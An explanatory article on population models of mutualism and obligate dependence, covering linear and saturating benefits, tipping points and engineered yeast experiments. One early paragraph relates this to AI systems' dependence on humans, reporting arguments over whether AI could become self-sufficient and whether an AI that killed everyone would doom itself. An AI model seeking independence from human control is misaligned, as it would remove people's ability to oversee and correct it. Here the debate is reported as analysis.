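# Mutualism, parasitism and obligate dependence in models of interacting populations

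## Population models of species that depend on each other

A population model is one or more equations that describe how the density of a species changes over time. Density is the number or total mass of individuals in a given area or volume. Models of interacting species add the effect that each population has on the other's growth. Since the 1920s ecologists have used them to study predators and their prey, species that compete for the same food, and mutualists, which are pairs of species that each do better with the other present. In *Ecological theory of mutualism*, a review of some ninety years of two-species models, Hale and Valdovinos (2021) note that nearly every species on Earth takes part in mutualism through pollination, seed dispersal, protection or an exchange of resources, and that about a third of crop production depends on animal pollinators.

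The first equations for mutualism appeared at about the same time as those for predation and competition, but almost forty years passed before ecologists returned to them in the 1970s. Most work since then has been about how two species that help each other can persist, and when their populations collapse. The answer depends largely on how much each species needs the other.

People also disagree about whether they are protected by the dependence of artificial intelligence (AI) systems on humans, who build their hardware, supply their power and repair what breaks. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AI systems could survive and grow with no humans at all. If she is right, the dependence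 may protect people only until then. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, thinks AI might never become self-sufficient.

### One population, then two

Let N be the density of a single species. Its rate of change is dN/dt, and dividing by N gives growth per individual. The simplest useful assumption is that growth per individual falls in a straight line as the population becomes denser:

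(1/N) dN/dt = r − sN

The intrinsic growth rate, r, is births minus deaths per individual when the population is sparse and has no partner. Self-limitation, s, is the amount by which each added unit of density lowers growth per individual, through crowding, hunger or disease. Take r = 1.2 and s = 1. At a density of 0.2 the population grows at a rate of 1.0 per individual, at a density of 2 it shrinks at a rate of 0.8, and at 1.2 it stands still. That resting density, r/s, is the carrying capacity. (Some textbooks, LibreTexts' *Dynamics of two Interacting Species* among them, write r + sN and give s a negative value, which comes to the same thing.)

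A second species with density M needs an equation of its own, and each equation needs a term for the partner:

(1/N) dN/dt = r₁ − s₁N + b₁M

(1/M) dM/dt = r₂ − s₂M + b₂N

Here b₁ is the effect of each unit of M on the growth per individual of N, and b₂ is the effect of each unit of N on the growth per individual of M. The two effects can differ in size and even in sign.

LibreTexts' *Phase Diagrams*, another chapter of the same textbook, works through a mild mutualism with r₁ = 1.2, r₂ = 0.8, both values of s at 1 and both values of b at 0.1. Alone, the species settle at 1.2 and 0.8. Together, they settle where both growth rates are zero, which requires N = 1.2 + 0.1M and M = 0.8 + 0.1N. Solving these gives N = 1.28/0.99, or about 1.29, and M of about 0.93. The first species is 8 percent denser than alone and the second is 16 percent denser. The scarcer species gains more because its partner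 is more abundant.

These equations leave out migration, differences in age and genes within a species, and non-random encounters between individuals. They also put no upper limit on the benefit to each species, which rises in proportion to its partner's density, so both populations can grow without limit when b₁ and b₂ are large.

### The sign of an interaction

Ecologists classify interactions by the sign of each species' effect on the other. In mutualism both species gain, and in commensalism one gains while the other is unaffected. In parasitism and predation one gains and the other loses, and in competition both lose. The signs of these effects are the signs of b₁ and b₂ in the equations above.

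Whether one population benefits from another depends on how it would fare alone. *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism* (Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment on two yeast strains, each of which could not make one amino acid and overproduced the one its partner needed. The experimenters diluted the cultures tenfold into fresh medium every day, so any population that held steady, sparse or dense, had to divide about 3.3 times a day (the base-2 logarithm of 10) to replace the cells removed. Because the growth rate at equilibrium was therefore the same whether or not a strain benefited, they instead compared the density each strain reached alone with the density it reached with its partner.

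By that measure, the two strains went from mutualism to parasitism to competition as the experimenters raised the amount of free amino acid in the medium. At the highest concentrations, the faster-growing strain began to displace the other altogether. These labels therefore describe a pair of species in a particular environment.

The effect of one species on another can also change with density alone. Bees pollinate raspberry flowers, but their visits can damage the pistil, which receives the pollen. *The costs and benefits of pollinator dependence* (Sáez, Morales and colleagues, 2018) simulates this using observations of commercial raspberries in western Argentina. Fruit quality, measured as the share of ovules that develop into the small segments of the berry, was highest at roughly 15 to 35 honey bee visits per flower. Further visits lowered it, and above 670 visits the fruit was worse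 than that of a flower no bee had visited.

Between about 35 and 670 visits, one more visit does harm, although the visits as a whole still do good. The literature on mutualism uses both comparisons. The definitions here compare having a partner with having none, so the bees count as mutualists over that whole range, even though the plant would do better with fewer of them. The evidence is limited because the simulation concerns fruit quality rather than the growth of a raspberry population, although its predictions held up without bias in 12 fields. In the models, a constant b₁ cannot change sign as M rises. Hale and Valdovinos describe two ways to represent such a reversal. A modeler can write the net effect as a curve that rises and then falls with density, or can model benefits and costs separately and subtract the costs from the benefits.

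### Facultative and obligate partners

The sign of r determines whether a species can survive without its partner, which is a separate question from whether it benefits from that partner. A population with r above zero can persist alone and is called facultative. One with r at or below zero dies out alone and is called obligate. Suppose that r₁ is −0.2 and b₁ is 0.1. Deaths exceed births by 0.2 per individual even when the population is sparse, and each unit of partner density M offsets 0.1 of that shortfall, so the population can grow only if M is above 2. Some modelers set r to exactly zero for obligate species. Such a population still dies out alone because the self-limitation term remains, but it does so more slowly.

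Among the models that Hale and Valdovinos review there are examples of every pairing:

- **Both facultative:** aphids and the ants that tend them. The ants feed on the aphids' sugary excretions and defend them from enemies, and in the model each can persist without the other.
- **One obligate:** plants and mycorrhizal fungi, which live on plant roots. The fungus supplies phosphorus from the soil and receives carbon. In one recent model the fungus cannot live without the plant, while the plant can live without the fungus.
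- **Both obligate:** leafcutter ants and the fungus they farm. The ants bring it cut leaves and eat what grows.

These assignments are partly modeling choices. An earlier model of plants and mycorrhizal fungi in the same review treats both partners as facultative.

Some species' dependence on a partner is clear from their anatomy. Hoek and colleagues give the example of tubeworms, which have no digestive system and get all their energy from bacteria that live with them. In the yeast strains they studied, dependence varied with the medium. The strain that could not make leucine survived alone only if the medium contained at least 32 micromoles of leucine per liter. At low concentrations of both amino acids, the strains were obligate mutualists, meaning that neither could survive without the other. At intermediate concentrations they were facultative mutualists, which benefit from each other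 but can survive alone. In a narrow range between these concentrations, only one strain needed the other.

A species can depend on another without benefiting it. *Impacts of invasion on a freshwater cleaning symbiosis* describes how branchiobdellidans, small relatives of leeches that live on crayfish, depend on their hosts to reproduce and spread. This dependence alone does not establish whether they help or harm the crayfish, since many parasites need their hosts just as completely.

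Without its partner, an obligate population would fall to a density of zero, so any population that survives with the partner counts as having gained, however sparse it is. A plus sign for an obligate species therefore shows that the partner keeps it in existence, but not that the species is doing well.

### How to read a phase diagram

Ecologists usually study a pair of populations on a phase diagram, with the density of one species, N, on the horizontal axis and the density of the other, M, on the vertical axis. Each point is a possible state of the pair, and arrows show the direction in which that state changes over time.

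The first thing to draw is the zero-growth line of each species, the set of density pairs at which that species neither grows nor shrinks. (Ecologists also call it a nullcline or isocline.) In the textbook mutualism above, the line for N is N = 1.2 + 0.1M. It leaves the horizontal axis at 1.2 and climbs steeply, leaning a little to the right. To the left of it N grows, and to the right N shrinks. The line for M, which is M = 0.8 + 0.1N, leaves the vertical axis at 0.8 and rises gently. Below it M grows, and above it M shrinks. Together the two lines cut the diagram into four regions. Putting one point from each region into the equations gives the direction of travel there:

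| Densities (N, M) | Growth per individual of N | Growth per individual of M | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | +0.75 | +0.35 | both rise |
| 2.0, 0.5 | −0.75 | +0.50 | N falls, M rises |
| 0.5, 1.5 | +0.85 | −0.65 | N rises, M falls |
| 2.0, 1.5 | −0.65 | −0.50 | both fall |

The pair moves from every region toward the point where the lines cross, at 1.29 and 0.93. Neither density changes at this point, so it is an equilibrium. It is stable because the pair returns to it after a small disturbance.

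The diagram has three more equilibria, because an absent species stays absent. One is at the origin, where both species are absent. The other two are at 1.2 on the horizontal axis, where the first species lives alone, and at 0.8 on the vertical axis, where the second does. All three are unstable. For example, if a few individuals of the second species arrive while the first is alone at 1.2, their population grows at a per-capita rate of 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.92, and the two species move toward coexistence.

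A phase diagram also shows whether a species needs its partner to survive. *A consumer–resource approach to the density-dependent population dynamics of mutualism* (Holland and DeAngelis, 2010) includes phase diagrams for every combination of facultative and obligate partners. A facultative species has an equilibrium on its own axis at the density it can sustain alone, while an obligate species' only equilibrium on its axis is the origin.

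When the zero-growth lines in a phase diagram are curves, they can cross more than once. The diagram may then have two or more stable equilibria, for instance one at coexistence and one at extinction, and the starting densities determine which one the two species reach. The boundary between the two sets of starting densities is the threshold, or separatrix. LibreTexts' *Phase Space* compares it to the ridge of a roof, with rain running down one side to coexistence and down the other to the origin, where both species are extinct. Somewhere on the ridge is an unstable equilibrium, a point where a marble could balance but the slightest push would send it down one side or the other.

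Two populations at a stable equilibrium return to it after a small disturbance, but a large enough disturbance can push them out of its basin of attraction.

Hoek and colleagues mapped such a boundary in living cultures. They started their yeast from 48 combinations of total density and strain ratio, in a medium so poor that each strain needed the other. The ratio quickly approached one to one. After that, cultures that had started dense enough slowly grew to coexistence, while those that had started too sparse or with too uneven a ratio died out. In a medium with eight times as much of both amino acids, where either strain could live alone, the cultures reached coexistence whatever their starting density and ratio.

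## Why linear mutual benefit leads to runaway growth and saturating benefit does not

In the textbook mutualism above, each unit of partner density added only 0.1 to growth per individual, and the two species settled a little above the densities they could reach alone. If the benefits are large enough, the same equations have no equilibrium where the two species coexist, and both populations grow forever.

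Ecologists have known about this runaway growth since 1935, when Gause and Witt reversed the sign of the interaction in the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of two competing species. According to Hale and Valdovinos, Gause and Witt were modeling a host and a symbiont (a species that lives in close contact with it), and their equations allowed only for partners that could survive alone. Gause and Witt already saw that infinite populations were unreasonable, and cited small laboratory ecosystems as evidence that the benefit should weaken as the populations grow.

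### The condition for a finite equilibrium

The two equations given earlier form a linear model, because each species' benefit (b₁M or b₂N) rises in proportion to its partner's density. Both populations stand still when s₁N = r₁ + b₁M and s₂M = r₂ + b₂N. Substituting the second into the first gives

N = (r₁s₂ + b₁r₂) / (s₁s₂ − b₁b₂)

If both partners are facultative, the numerator is positive, so N is positive and finite only if the denominator is also positive. This requires the product of the two benefits to be smaller than the product of the two self-limitations (b₁b₂ < s₁s₂).

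The products come from a feedback loop. One extra unit of N raises the resting density of M by b₂/s₂, and each extra unit of M raises the resting density of N by b₁/s₁, so one round of the loop adds b₁b₂/(s₁s₂) further units of N. The total increase converges if this ratio is below 1, because each round adds less than the one before, and grows without limit if the ratio is 1 or more.

Two identical species with r = s = 1 each settle at a density of 1 when alone and 1/(1 − b) when together, which is 2 when b is 0.5, 10 when b is 0.9 and 100 when b is 0.99. At b = 1, the partner's help cancels the effect of crowding, and both populations grow exponentially without limit. When b is above 1, they grow faster than exponentially. At b = 1.5, two populations that start at a density of 1 reach infinite density after about 1.1 units of time, which is how long a sparse population with no partner would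 take to triple.

The condition limits the product b₁b₂, so one partner can benefit a great deal if the other benefits little. With b₁ = 4, b₂ = 0.2 and every r and s still at 1, the product is 0.8 and the species settle at densities of 25 and 6. Raising b₂ to 0.25 brings the product to 1 and removes the equilibrium.

Runaway growth also depends on where the benefit enters the equation. In 1981 Addicott, who studied ants and aphids, published a model in which the partner multiplies the whole growth rate:

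(1/N) dN/dt = r(1 − N/K)(1 + aM/K)

Here K is the carrying capacity and a is the strength of the benefit. Growth stops at N = K whatever the partner's density, so the partner speeds up recovery from low numbers but does not raise the equilibrium density. This model is always stable, even though its benefit is linear.

### Whether runaway growth is a flaw

In the 1970s Robert May, who was studying the stability of many-species ecosystems, called the unbounded growth a "silly solution". He objected that no real population becomes infinite, so the equations must lack something essential. Around the same time, some theorists concluded that mutualism destabilizes communities and should therefore be rare in nature.

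Vandermeer and Boucher (1978) disagreed, arguing that two populations that grow without limit are at least not dying out, and that whether species persist is a more useful biological question than whether they return to an equilibrium after a small disturbance. In *The Ecology of Mutualism*, Boucher, James and Keeler (1982) went further and called the usual criteria for stability "probably irrelevant" to whether species exist in the real world.

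The argument is correct about survival, but facultative partners would survive anyway, since each grows from low numbers even when alone. The linear model still cannot predict how abundant strong mutualists will be, because something it leaves out must eventually stop their growth.

### Benefits that level off

The usual remedy is a saturating benefit, one that rises with partner density but levels off:

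(1/N) dN/dt = r + βM/(h + M) − sN

The partner can add up to β to growth per individual, and it adds half of that when its density, M, equals h. When the partner is scarce, the benefit is close to (β/h)M, as in a linear model with b = β/h. When the partner is abundant, the benefit approaches β but never reaches it, so growth per individual is always less than r + β − sN. This bound is zero or negative once N reaches (r + β)/s, so the population cannot grow past that density, however many partners it has.

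The table compares the two models for identical species with r = s = h = 1, so that β and b have the same effect when the partner is scarce.

| Benefit per unit of a scarce partner | Resting density, linear benefit | Resting density, saturating benefit | Upper limit, saturating benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.28 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.55 | 1.9 |
| 1 | none | 1.62 | 2 |
| 10 | none | 10.10 | 11 |

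When the benefit saturates, the zero-growth line of N on a phase diagram bends upward instead of staying straight, and approaches a vertical line at N = (r + β)/s. The line for M flattens in the same way. If both partners are facultative, the two lines always cross at a stable equilibrium, however strong the benefit.

Only one of the two benefits has to saturate to prevent runaway growth. Suppose N's benefit saturates with β = 1, so N cannot exceed 2, while M's benefit is linear and adds 5 for every unit of N. M then cannot exceed 1 + 5 × 2 = 11. The populations settle at about N = 1.91 and M = 10.57.

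Saturation caps the benefit, but crowding is still needed to stop growth. Without crowding (s = 0), a facultative population would keep growing exponentially at a rate of up to r + β. Hale and Valdovinos note that most of these models include a self-limitation term with little or no discussion of what causes it.

### What levels off in nature

One cause of saturation is that animals have limited time. Suppose that a bee finds aM flowers per unit of time spent searching, where M is now the density of flowers, and that each flower takes it a time T to handle. If it makes v visits per unit of time, it has only 1 − Tv left for searching, so v = aM(1 − Tv). Solving for v gives

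v = aM / (1 + aTM)

This is the saturating form again, with a maximum of 1/T and half of that maximum at a flower density of 1/(aT). A bee that needs five seconds per flower cannot visit more than 720 in an hour, however many flowers there are. Ecologists had long used this curve for predators eating prey, and in 1989 Wright applied the same reasoning to mutualists.

The bee's limited time affects the plants differently. If A bees share N plants with one flower each, each plant receives Av/N visits, or aA/(1 + aTN). That number is proportional to the density of bees, but it falls as the plants become denser and compete for visits. The bee's benefit, by contrast, saturates with the density of its partner. Soberón and Martinez del Rio based a pollination model on the plants' side of this relationship in 1981.

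A benefit of βM/(h + N), which declines with recipient density, sets no fixed ceiling on the recipient population. With β, h, r and s all at 1, the population would settle at about 10 with a partner density of 100, and at about 100 with a partner density of 10,000. If the benefit saturated with partner density instead, the population would settle just below 2 in both cases. Recipient saturation still prevents runaway growth, because a tenfold increase in one population requires a hundredfold increase in the other, and both partners cannot meet that requirement at once.

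A plant's benefit can also level off with partner density, because there is only so much for the partner to do. Holland, DeAngelis and Bronstein (2002), in *Population Dynamics and Mutualism*, point out that each additional pollinator adds less as the share of pollinated flowers approaches one. Similarly, once a colony of ants guarding a plant against leaf-eating insects reaches some size, more ants do not reduce the damage further. The benefit from animals that disperse seeds also levels off if the seeds have a limited number of places to germinate.

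Holland and colleagues suspected that net effects that level off are the most widespread kind in nature. They gave examples and a mechanism for each, but did not survey how common such effects are.

### Crowding that intensifies

A benefit can also stay linear if self-limitation is not. In all the equations so far, each added individual lowers growth per individual by the same amount. Moore and colleagues, whose model Hale and Valdovinos include in their review, replaced sN with sN^θ:

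(1/N) dN/dt = r + bM − sN^θ

When the exponent θ is above 1, each added individual increases the harm from crowding by more than the one before, so crowding eventually outweighs any linear benefit. With r = s = 1 and θ = 2, two identical species settle where N² = 1 + bN, so N is 1.62 for b = 1 and 10.10 for b = 10.

These are the same densities as in the table of saturating benefits. For these values the two models lead to the same equation, so an experimenter cannot tell from the equilibrium density of such a pair which mechanism limits its growth. Adding partners and seeing whether the recipient population levels off could distinguish the two mechanisms.

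Moore and colleagues worked mainly by numerical simulation. *Facultative Mutualisms and θ-Logistic Growth* (2023) gives proofs, using a test that covers both remedies. The test divides each population's gains per individual by its losses as both populations grow very large in a fixed ratio to each other. If some ratio makes both results less than 1, the populations cannot grow without limit.

In the linear model the two results are b₁M/(s₁N) and b₂N/(s₂M). Their product is b₁b₂/(s₁s₂) for any ratio of N to M, so both can be below 1 only if b₁b₂/(s₁s₂) is below 1, which is the condition derived above. With saturating benefits or accelerating crowding, both results fall toward zero as the populations grow, so there is no longer a condition on the strength of the benefit.

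When θ is below 1, the effect of crowding rises more and more slowly as density increases, so the risk of runaway growth is greater than in the original model. With θ = 0.5 and b = 0.2, identical partners have a stable equilibrium at a density of 1.91 and an unstable one at 13.09. If both start above 13.09, they grow without limit. If b exceeds 0.25, they do so from any positive starting density.

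This matters because decelerating crowding appears to be common. The same 2023 paper cites data from Sibly and colleagues on mammals, birds, fish and insects, in which an average of 78 percent of cases were decelerating. Hale and Valdovinos give flowering plants as an example of accelerating crowding, so this second remedy may suit some mutualists better than others. Saturating benefits prevent runaway growth in either case. With β = 1 and θ = 0.5, the ceiling only rises from 2 to 4.

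### Partners that relieve crowding

Runaway growth returns when the partner's benefit consists of reducing self-limitation. Animals that carry seeds away from the parent plant can have this effect, because seeds and seedlings often die in greater numbers where they are crowded together. The simplest version, which Hale and Valdovinos trace to Wolin and Lawlor (1984), is

(1/N) dN/dt = r − (s − bM)N

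Once M exceeds s/b, the term in brackets is negative, and crowding raises growth instead of lowering it: each added member of the population makes the others grow faster. With r = s = 1 and b = 0.2, two identical partner populations each settle at 1.38 if they start at low density, but grow without limit if both start above 3.62.

Saturation prevents runaway growth only if the benefit levels off before it cancels self-limitation. If the partner reduces the self-limitation coefficient s by βM/(h + M) and β is smaller than s, some self-limitation always remains and N cannot exceed r/(s − β). If β is larger than s, enough partners can remove self-limitation altogether. With r = s = h = 1 and β = 1.2, two identical species grow without limit from any starting density. Something else must then limit them, such as the number of places where seeds can germinate.

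### What ninety years of models agree on

Hale and Valdovinos found that most of the two-species models they reviewed behave alike, although the models describe systems as different as lichens, pollinators and hermit crabs. Where coexistence is possible, it is stable at high density as long as benefits are limited, costs accumulate or crowding accelerates. When at least one partner is obligate, nearly all the models also have a low-density threshold below which an obligate partner dies out.

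The review also reverses an earlier conclusion about strong mutualism. In the linear model, facultative partners avoid runaway growth only if the benefits are weak. When benefits saturate, strong benefits do not cause runaway growth, and obligate partners need them to survive.

Some of this agreement was to be expected, because many of the models combine a saturating benefit with ordinary self-limitation, which produces the ceiling of (r + β)/s whatever the species. The review also covers only closed populations of two species that mix at random. It leaves out the evolution of mutualism and the game theory that biologists use to study it, and mostly omits spatial structure and third species. Hale and Valdovinos cite other work in which space, predators and competitors also stabilize mutualisms, so these omissions do not obviously favor their conclusion.

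There is less evidence from nature. Most field studies measure how a partner benefits individuals, such as by increasing the number of fruits a plant bears, but these benefits may not change the size of the population. Ford and colleagues, whom the review cites, found in 2015 that ants increased a plant's fruit production but not its population growth. In 1982, Boucher and colleagues complained that few studies had shown that both species in a supposed mutualism gained in either fitness or population growth.

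In *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism*, Mian, Billiard and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this behavior depends on the choice of equations. They left the growth functions unspecified, so a partner's effect can change in size or sign with density. They required mainly that each species have a single unbroken zero-growth line, with growth on one side and decline on the other, and that the two lines cross wherever they meet.

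If crowding always lowers growth, the equilibria along such a line must alternate between stable points and saddle points, which attract the populations from some directions and repel them in others. Any two stable states of coexistence therefore have a saddle between them, which can mark the threshold between starting densities that lead to one state and those that lead to the other. The example with decelerating crowding has the same pattern, with a stable point at 1.91 and a saddle at 13.09. The theorem does not rule out runaway growth beyond the last saddle. Whether it occurs depends on how benefits and crowding compare at high density.

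Mian and colleagues also proved that two populations cannot cycle forever if crowding always lowers the growth of both. In the cycles they constructed, one species harms its partner at some densities and helps it at others, and one of the two species, when sparse, grows faster per individual as its own density rises. They know of no field record of lasting cycles driven by mutualism, though long surveys of mutualist populations are scarce.

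## Obligate partners, minimum densities and sudden collapse

If both partners are obligate, a pair that would persist at high density can die out from a low one. To find where the boundary lies, replace r in the saturating model with −d, where d is the rate at which deaths exceed births in a sparse population without a partner:

(1/N) dN/dt = −d + βM/(h + M) − sN

(1/M) dM/dt = −d + βN/(h + N) − sM

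The two species are identical here, and β is again the largest benefit a partner can give.

### Two stable outcomes

If d, h and s are 1, β is 5, and both populations start at the same density, x, they stay equal and each grows at a rate of −1 + 5x/(1 + x) − x per individual. The rate is −0.37 at x = 0.2, where partners are too scarce, +0.5 at x = 1, and −0.25 at x = 3, where crowding outweighs the benefit. The rate is zero when x² − 3x + 1 = 0, at densities of 0.38 and 2.62.

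Pairs that start above 0.38 settle at 2.62, and pairs that start below it die out. Extinction is therefore also a stable state, so if a few individuals of each species are released where both are absent, they die out. When the starting densities differ, the threshold is a curve on the phase diagram that passes through (0.38, 0.38) and slopes downward, so abundance in one population can partly make up for scarcity in the other.

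The linear model also has a threshold, but no stable state above it. Hale and Valdovinos report Vandermeer and Boucher's finding that obligate partners die out if linear benefits are weak. If the benefits are strong, the partners either die out or grow without limit, depending on their starting densities.

### The tipping point

As β falls, the threshold rises and the stable density drops, until the two meet at a density of 1 when β is 4.

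| β | Threshold | Stable density | Rate of recovery from a small shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 2.62 | 1.62 |
| 4.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4.1 | 0.73 | 1.37 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| below 4 | none | none | none |

If the maximum benefit from the partner, β, is below 4, both populations die out from any starting density. Just below this threshold, β is still almost four times the rate of loss, d. Exceeding d is not enough because real partners are never infinitely abundant, so the benefit stays below its maximum, and crowding further reduces growth. Two identical species can coexist only if β is at least (√d + √(sh))², which is 4 with these numbers.

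The last column of the table gives the rate at which both populations return to equilibrium after losing the same small number of individuals. This rate falls to zero at the tipping point, but a difference between the two populations still shrinks at a rate of at least 2. A pair close to collapse should therefore recover its usual ratio quickly but its usual total slowly.

The yeast of Hoek and colleagues behaved this way in the poor medium, close to the conditions for collapse. In a rich medium, where the strains competed, the total settled quickly, but the ratio had still not settled after five days. Hoek and colleagues suggest using this difference as an early warning of collapse. However, they compared cultures in different media and did not forecast the collapse of a culture as its medium deteriorated.

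### Slow decline and difficult recovery

Just past the tipping point, the populations fall slowly. At β = 3.9 and a density of 1, growth per individual is only −0.05. Two equal populations take about 15 units of time to fall from a density of 2 to 0.5 at β = 3.9 and about 57 at β = 3.99, compared with 2.5 at β = 3. An observer who sees such a slowly declining pair near a density of 1 could easily mistake it for a stable one.

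The delay also leaves time for a rescue. If β returns to 5 while both populations are still above 0.38, they recover. Once they fall to 0.2, β must exceed 7.2 for them to recover, and at 0.1 it must exceed 12.1. If both species have disappeared, raising β cannot bring them back without a reintroduction.

Hysteresis is easiest to see if neither population can disappear completely. If immigration adds 0.05 to each population per unit of time, the pair collapses to a density of about 0.06 when β falls to about 3.9. When β rises back to 5, both populations stay below 0.1, although their density was above 2.6 at the same β before the collapse. They recover only when β passes about 6.6.

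### When the abundant partner is in danger

Suppose that β is 5 and both populations are at 2.62 when a disease reduces M to 0.05. M now has many partners and almost no crowding, so it grows at a rate of 2.57 per individual. With so few partners, N receives a benefit of only 0.24 per individual. It loses 1 from the excess of deaths and 2.62 from crowding, so it shrinks at a rate of 3.38 per individual.

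M increases about fivefold, to 0.25. By then N has fallen to about 0.33, too low to support any further growth in M, and both populations die out. Obligate species are vulnerable to this kind of collapse because they cannot sustain themselves while a partner recovers. A facultative species would only fall to the density it can sustain alone.

Raising M from 0.05 to 0.07 at the start saves both species, even though M is the population that is growing. Adding to N could also work, but it would take an increase of about 0.85, roughly 70 times the smallest addition to M that works. If M started at 0.01, no addition to N would help, because a crowded N would shrink before M had time to multiply.

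Hale and Valdovinos likewise conclude that conservation managers should supplement the sparse species, even if it already seems to be recovering, because this would save its abundant partner from extinction. A manager who looked only at current trends would instead support the abundant species, because it is the one in decline.

### Populations that suffer from their own rarity

In this example, low density did not directly harm M. When N was abundant, M grew fastest at its lowest density. Some populations decline when rare no matter how many partners they have, which ecologists call an Allee effect.

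Hale and Valdovinos describe a model of plants that can reproduce only if animals bring pollen from another plant. When these plants are too sparse, they do not attract enough visits to replace themselves. In a simple version with the same numbers as before, pollinators are so common that only the density of the plants, N, limits pollination, and the benefit to each plant is 5N/(1 + N). Growth per individual is then −1 + 5N/(1 + N) − N. The threshold is again 0.38, but it now applies to the plants' own density. Below it, the plants die out even if more pollinators are added.

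In both cases the remedy is to add to the rare population, but the symptoms differ. A threshold caused by a scarce partner can show itself as a rare population that grows while an abundant one shrinks. With an Allee effect of the plants' kind, the rare population itself shrinks although its partner is abundant. Hale and Valdovinos found this to be the least common kind of threshold in models of mutualism. (Collapse can also begin with a partner that is too abundant and exploits the rarer one, in which case they recommend making the two densities more equal.)

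In the symmetric example, when both densities are below 0.38, each species declines because the other is rare. The pair therefore shows an Allee effect, even though neither species has one when its partner's density is held fixed. Vet, Gelens and Gonze (2020), in *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect*, reached a similar result. They started with a model of two microbes that feed each other, with separate equations for the nutrients, and reduced it to a simpler growth model that explains why the initial population sizes determine whether the microbes survive or go extinct.

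### When one partner can live alone

The table shows what happens as N becomes able to survive without M. An intrinsic growth rate, r, replaces −d in N's equation and rises from −1 to 1, while M remains obligate and every other number stays the same. Densities are in the order N, M.

| r of N | Density of N alone | Point on the threshold | Stable coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.38, 0.38 | 2.62, 2.62 |
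| 0 | 0 | 0.27, 0.06 | 3.73, 2.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26, 0.03 | 3.84, 2.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | none | 4.00, 3.00 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 4.79, 3.14 |

The threshold persists when r is only slightly above zero. When r is 0.1, N can live alone at a density of 0.1, but a sparse M grows only if N is above 0.25. M can therefore still die out if it starts too low, while N survives. At r = 1, N always returns to a density of at least 1, where a sparse M grows at a rate of 1.5 per individual. M then recovers from any density above zero, although it still cannot live without N.

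Graves, Peckham and Pastor (2006), in *A 2D Differential Equations Model for Mutualism*, studied this transition by varying the intrinsic growth rates of both species and mapping the outcome for each combination. They found the same intermediate zone when mutualism is strong, in which one species can live alone but its obligate partner survives only if the pair starts above a threshold.

In their equations, unlike those above, the partner raises a species' growth toward a fixed maximum, R, so the higher a species' growth rate alone, r, the less it gains from the partnership. At partner density M, its growth rate per individual before crowding is R − (R − r)e^(−kM), where k sets how quickly the benefit levels off. Raising r still increases this rate at every value of M, so the newly independent species becomes denser, which helps its obligate partner.

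Lichens of the genus *Peltigera* may be an example of such a pair. The fungus is obligate, while the cyanobacteria that supply it with nitrogen can usually live alone. Graves and colleagues proposed testing their model on lichens but did not run the experiment. They also suggested that pairs with two obligate partners may be rare in nature, because in their diagram such pairs coexisted over only a small range of growth rates. This is weak evidence, since the size of that range depends on the other parameters and evolution need not produce all growth rates equally often.

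In both models, N's independence does not by itself harm M. M's growth depends on N's density but not on whether N needs M, and greater independence only raises that density. M suffers only if something else also changes, for example if N provides less of its service, takes more from M, or competes with M for something both need.

Competition explains why one yeast strain displaced the other in the richest media Hoek and colleagues tested. In their model, each strain's growth is multiplied by 1 − X − Y, where X and Y are the densities of the two strains, so each additional cell of either strain slows the growth of both. The strains are nearly identical genetically and compete for almost everything except the two amino acids they exchange. In the richest media they no longer needed this exchange, but they still competed. In simulations where the strains' other needs overlapped less, both benefited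 under a wider range of conditions.

### Engineered yeast

Experimenters can test these predictions by building pairs of microbes that cannot live apart. Shou, Ram and Vilar (2007), in *Synthetic cooperation in engineered yeast populations*, made one yeast strain that needed adenine and overproduced lysine, and another that needed lysine and overproduced adenine. In a medium containing neither substance, a mixture of the two strains could grow from a low density to about 50 million cells per milliliter. A mixture of similar strains without the overproduction mutations died out.

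Both strains released their product mainly as their cells died. After the experimenters removed the nutrients, each strain grew for about 10 hours on what its cells had stored. The strain that needed lysine then began to die, releasing adenine. The other strain survived until about 70 hours and released its lysine only then, when most of the cells that needed it were dead.

Shou and colleagues measured how much each dying cell supplied and how much each new cell consumed. By their figures, one round of exchange could replace a dead cell about 22 times over, while survival requires only one replacement. The pair still needed a minimum density, because if the cells were too sparse, the released lysine was too dilute for the surviving cells to take it up faster than they were dying. They calculated that the strain supplying lysine had to reach a peak of at least about 60,000 cells per milliliter.

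Cultures that started well above the minimum, at a total of about 500,000 cells per milliliter, all survived when the ratio of the two strains was between 1 to 100,000 and 10,000 to 1. At more extreme ratios, where the rarer strain was down to a few cells, only some survived. Of three cultures started near the minimum, with 11,000 cells per milliliter of each strain, two grew and one died. Cultures that started well below the minimum never survived. The equations above give a sharp threshold, but in living cultures the outcome near it depends on chance.

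The minimum density also fell over time. At first, cultures near their maximum density could survive being diluted 1,000- to 10,000-fold. After ten rounds of dilution and regrowth, or about 70 generations, they typically survived dilutions 100 times greater. Shou and colleagues had not determined whether the cells had become better at enduring starvation or at supplying their partners.

### Larger communities and failing partnerships

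In *Differences in the fitness effects of traded resources shape traits and persistence*, Agarwal, Curé and colleagues (2026) built larger communities from descendants of the same yeast. Each community had four strains that overproduced adenine and four that overproduced lysine. They moved a tenth of each culture to fresh medium every two days for four weeks.

Without added adenine or lysine, 62 percent of the communities kept all four lysine producers, but only 8 percent kept all four adenine producers, which need lysine and die sooner when starved. Strains that made the same nutrient competed for the one their partners made, so these losses do not reflect only a threshold between two species. But when the medium supplied a little of both nutrients, every strain survived despite this competition.

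Bacterial pairs have been less reliable. Ye, Yang and Bai (2025), in *Asymmetric metabolic adaptations undermine stability in microbial syntrophy*, used two strains of *Escherichia coli*, one unable to make lysine and the other unable to make arginine. They started mixtures at about 200,000 cells per milliliter, with either strain outnumbering the other by up to 100 to 1. The mixtures quickly converged on a ratio of two lysine-requiring cells to one arginine-requiring cell.

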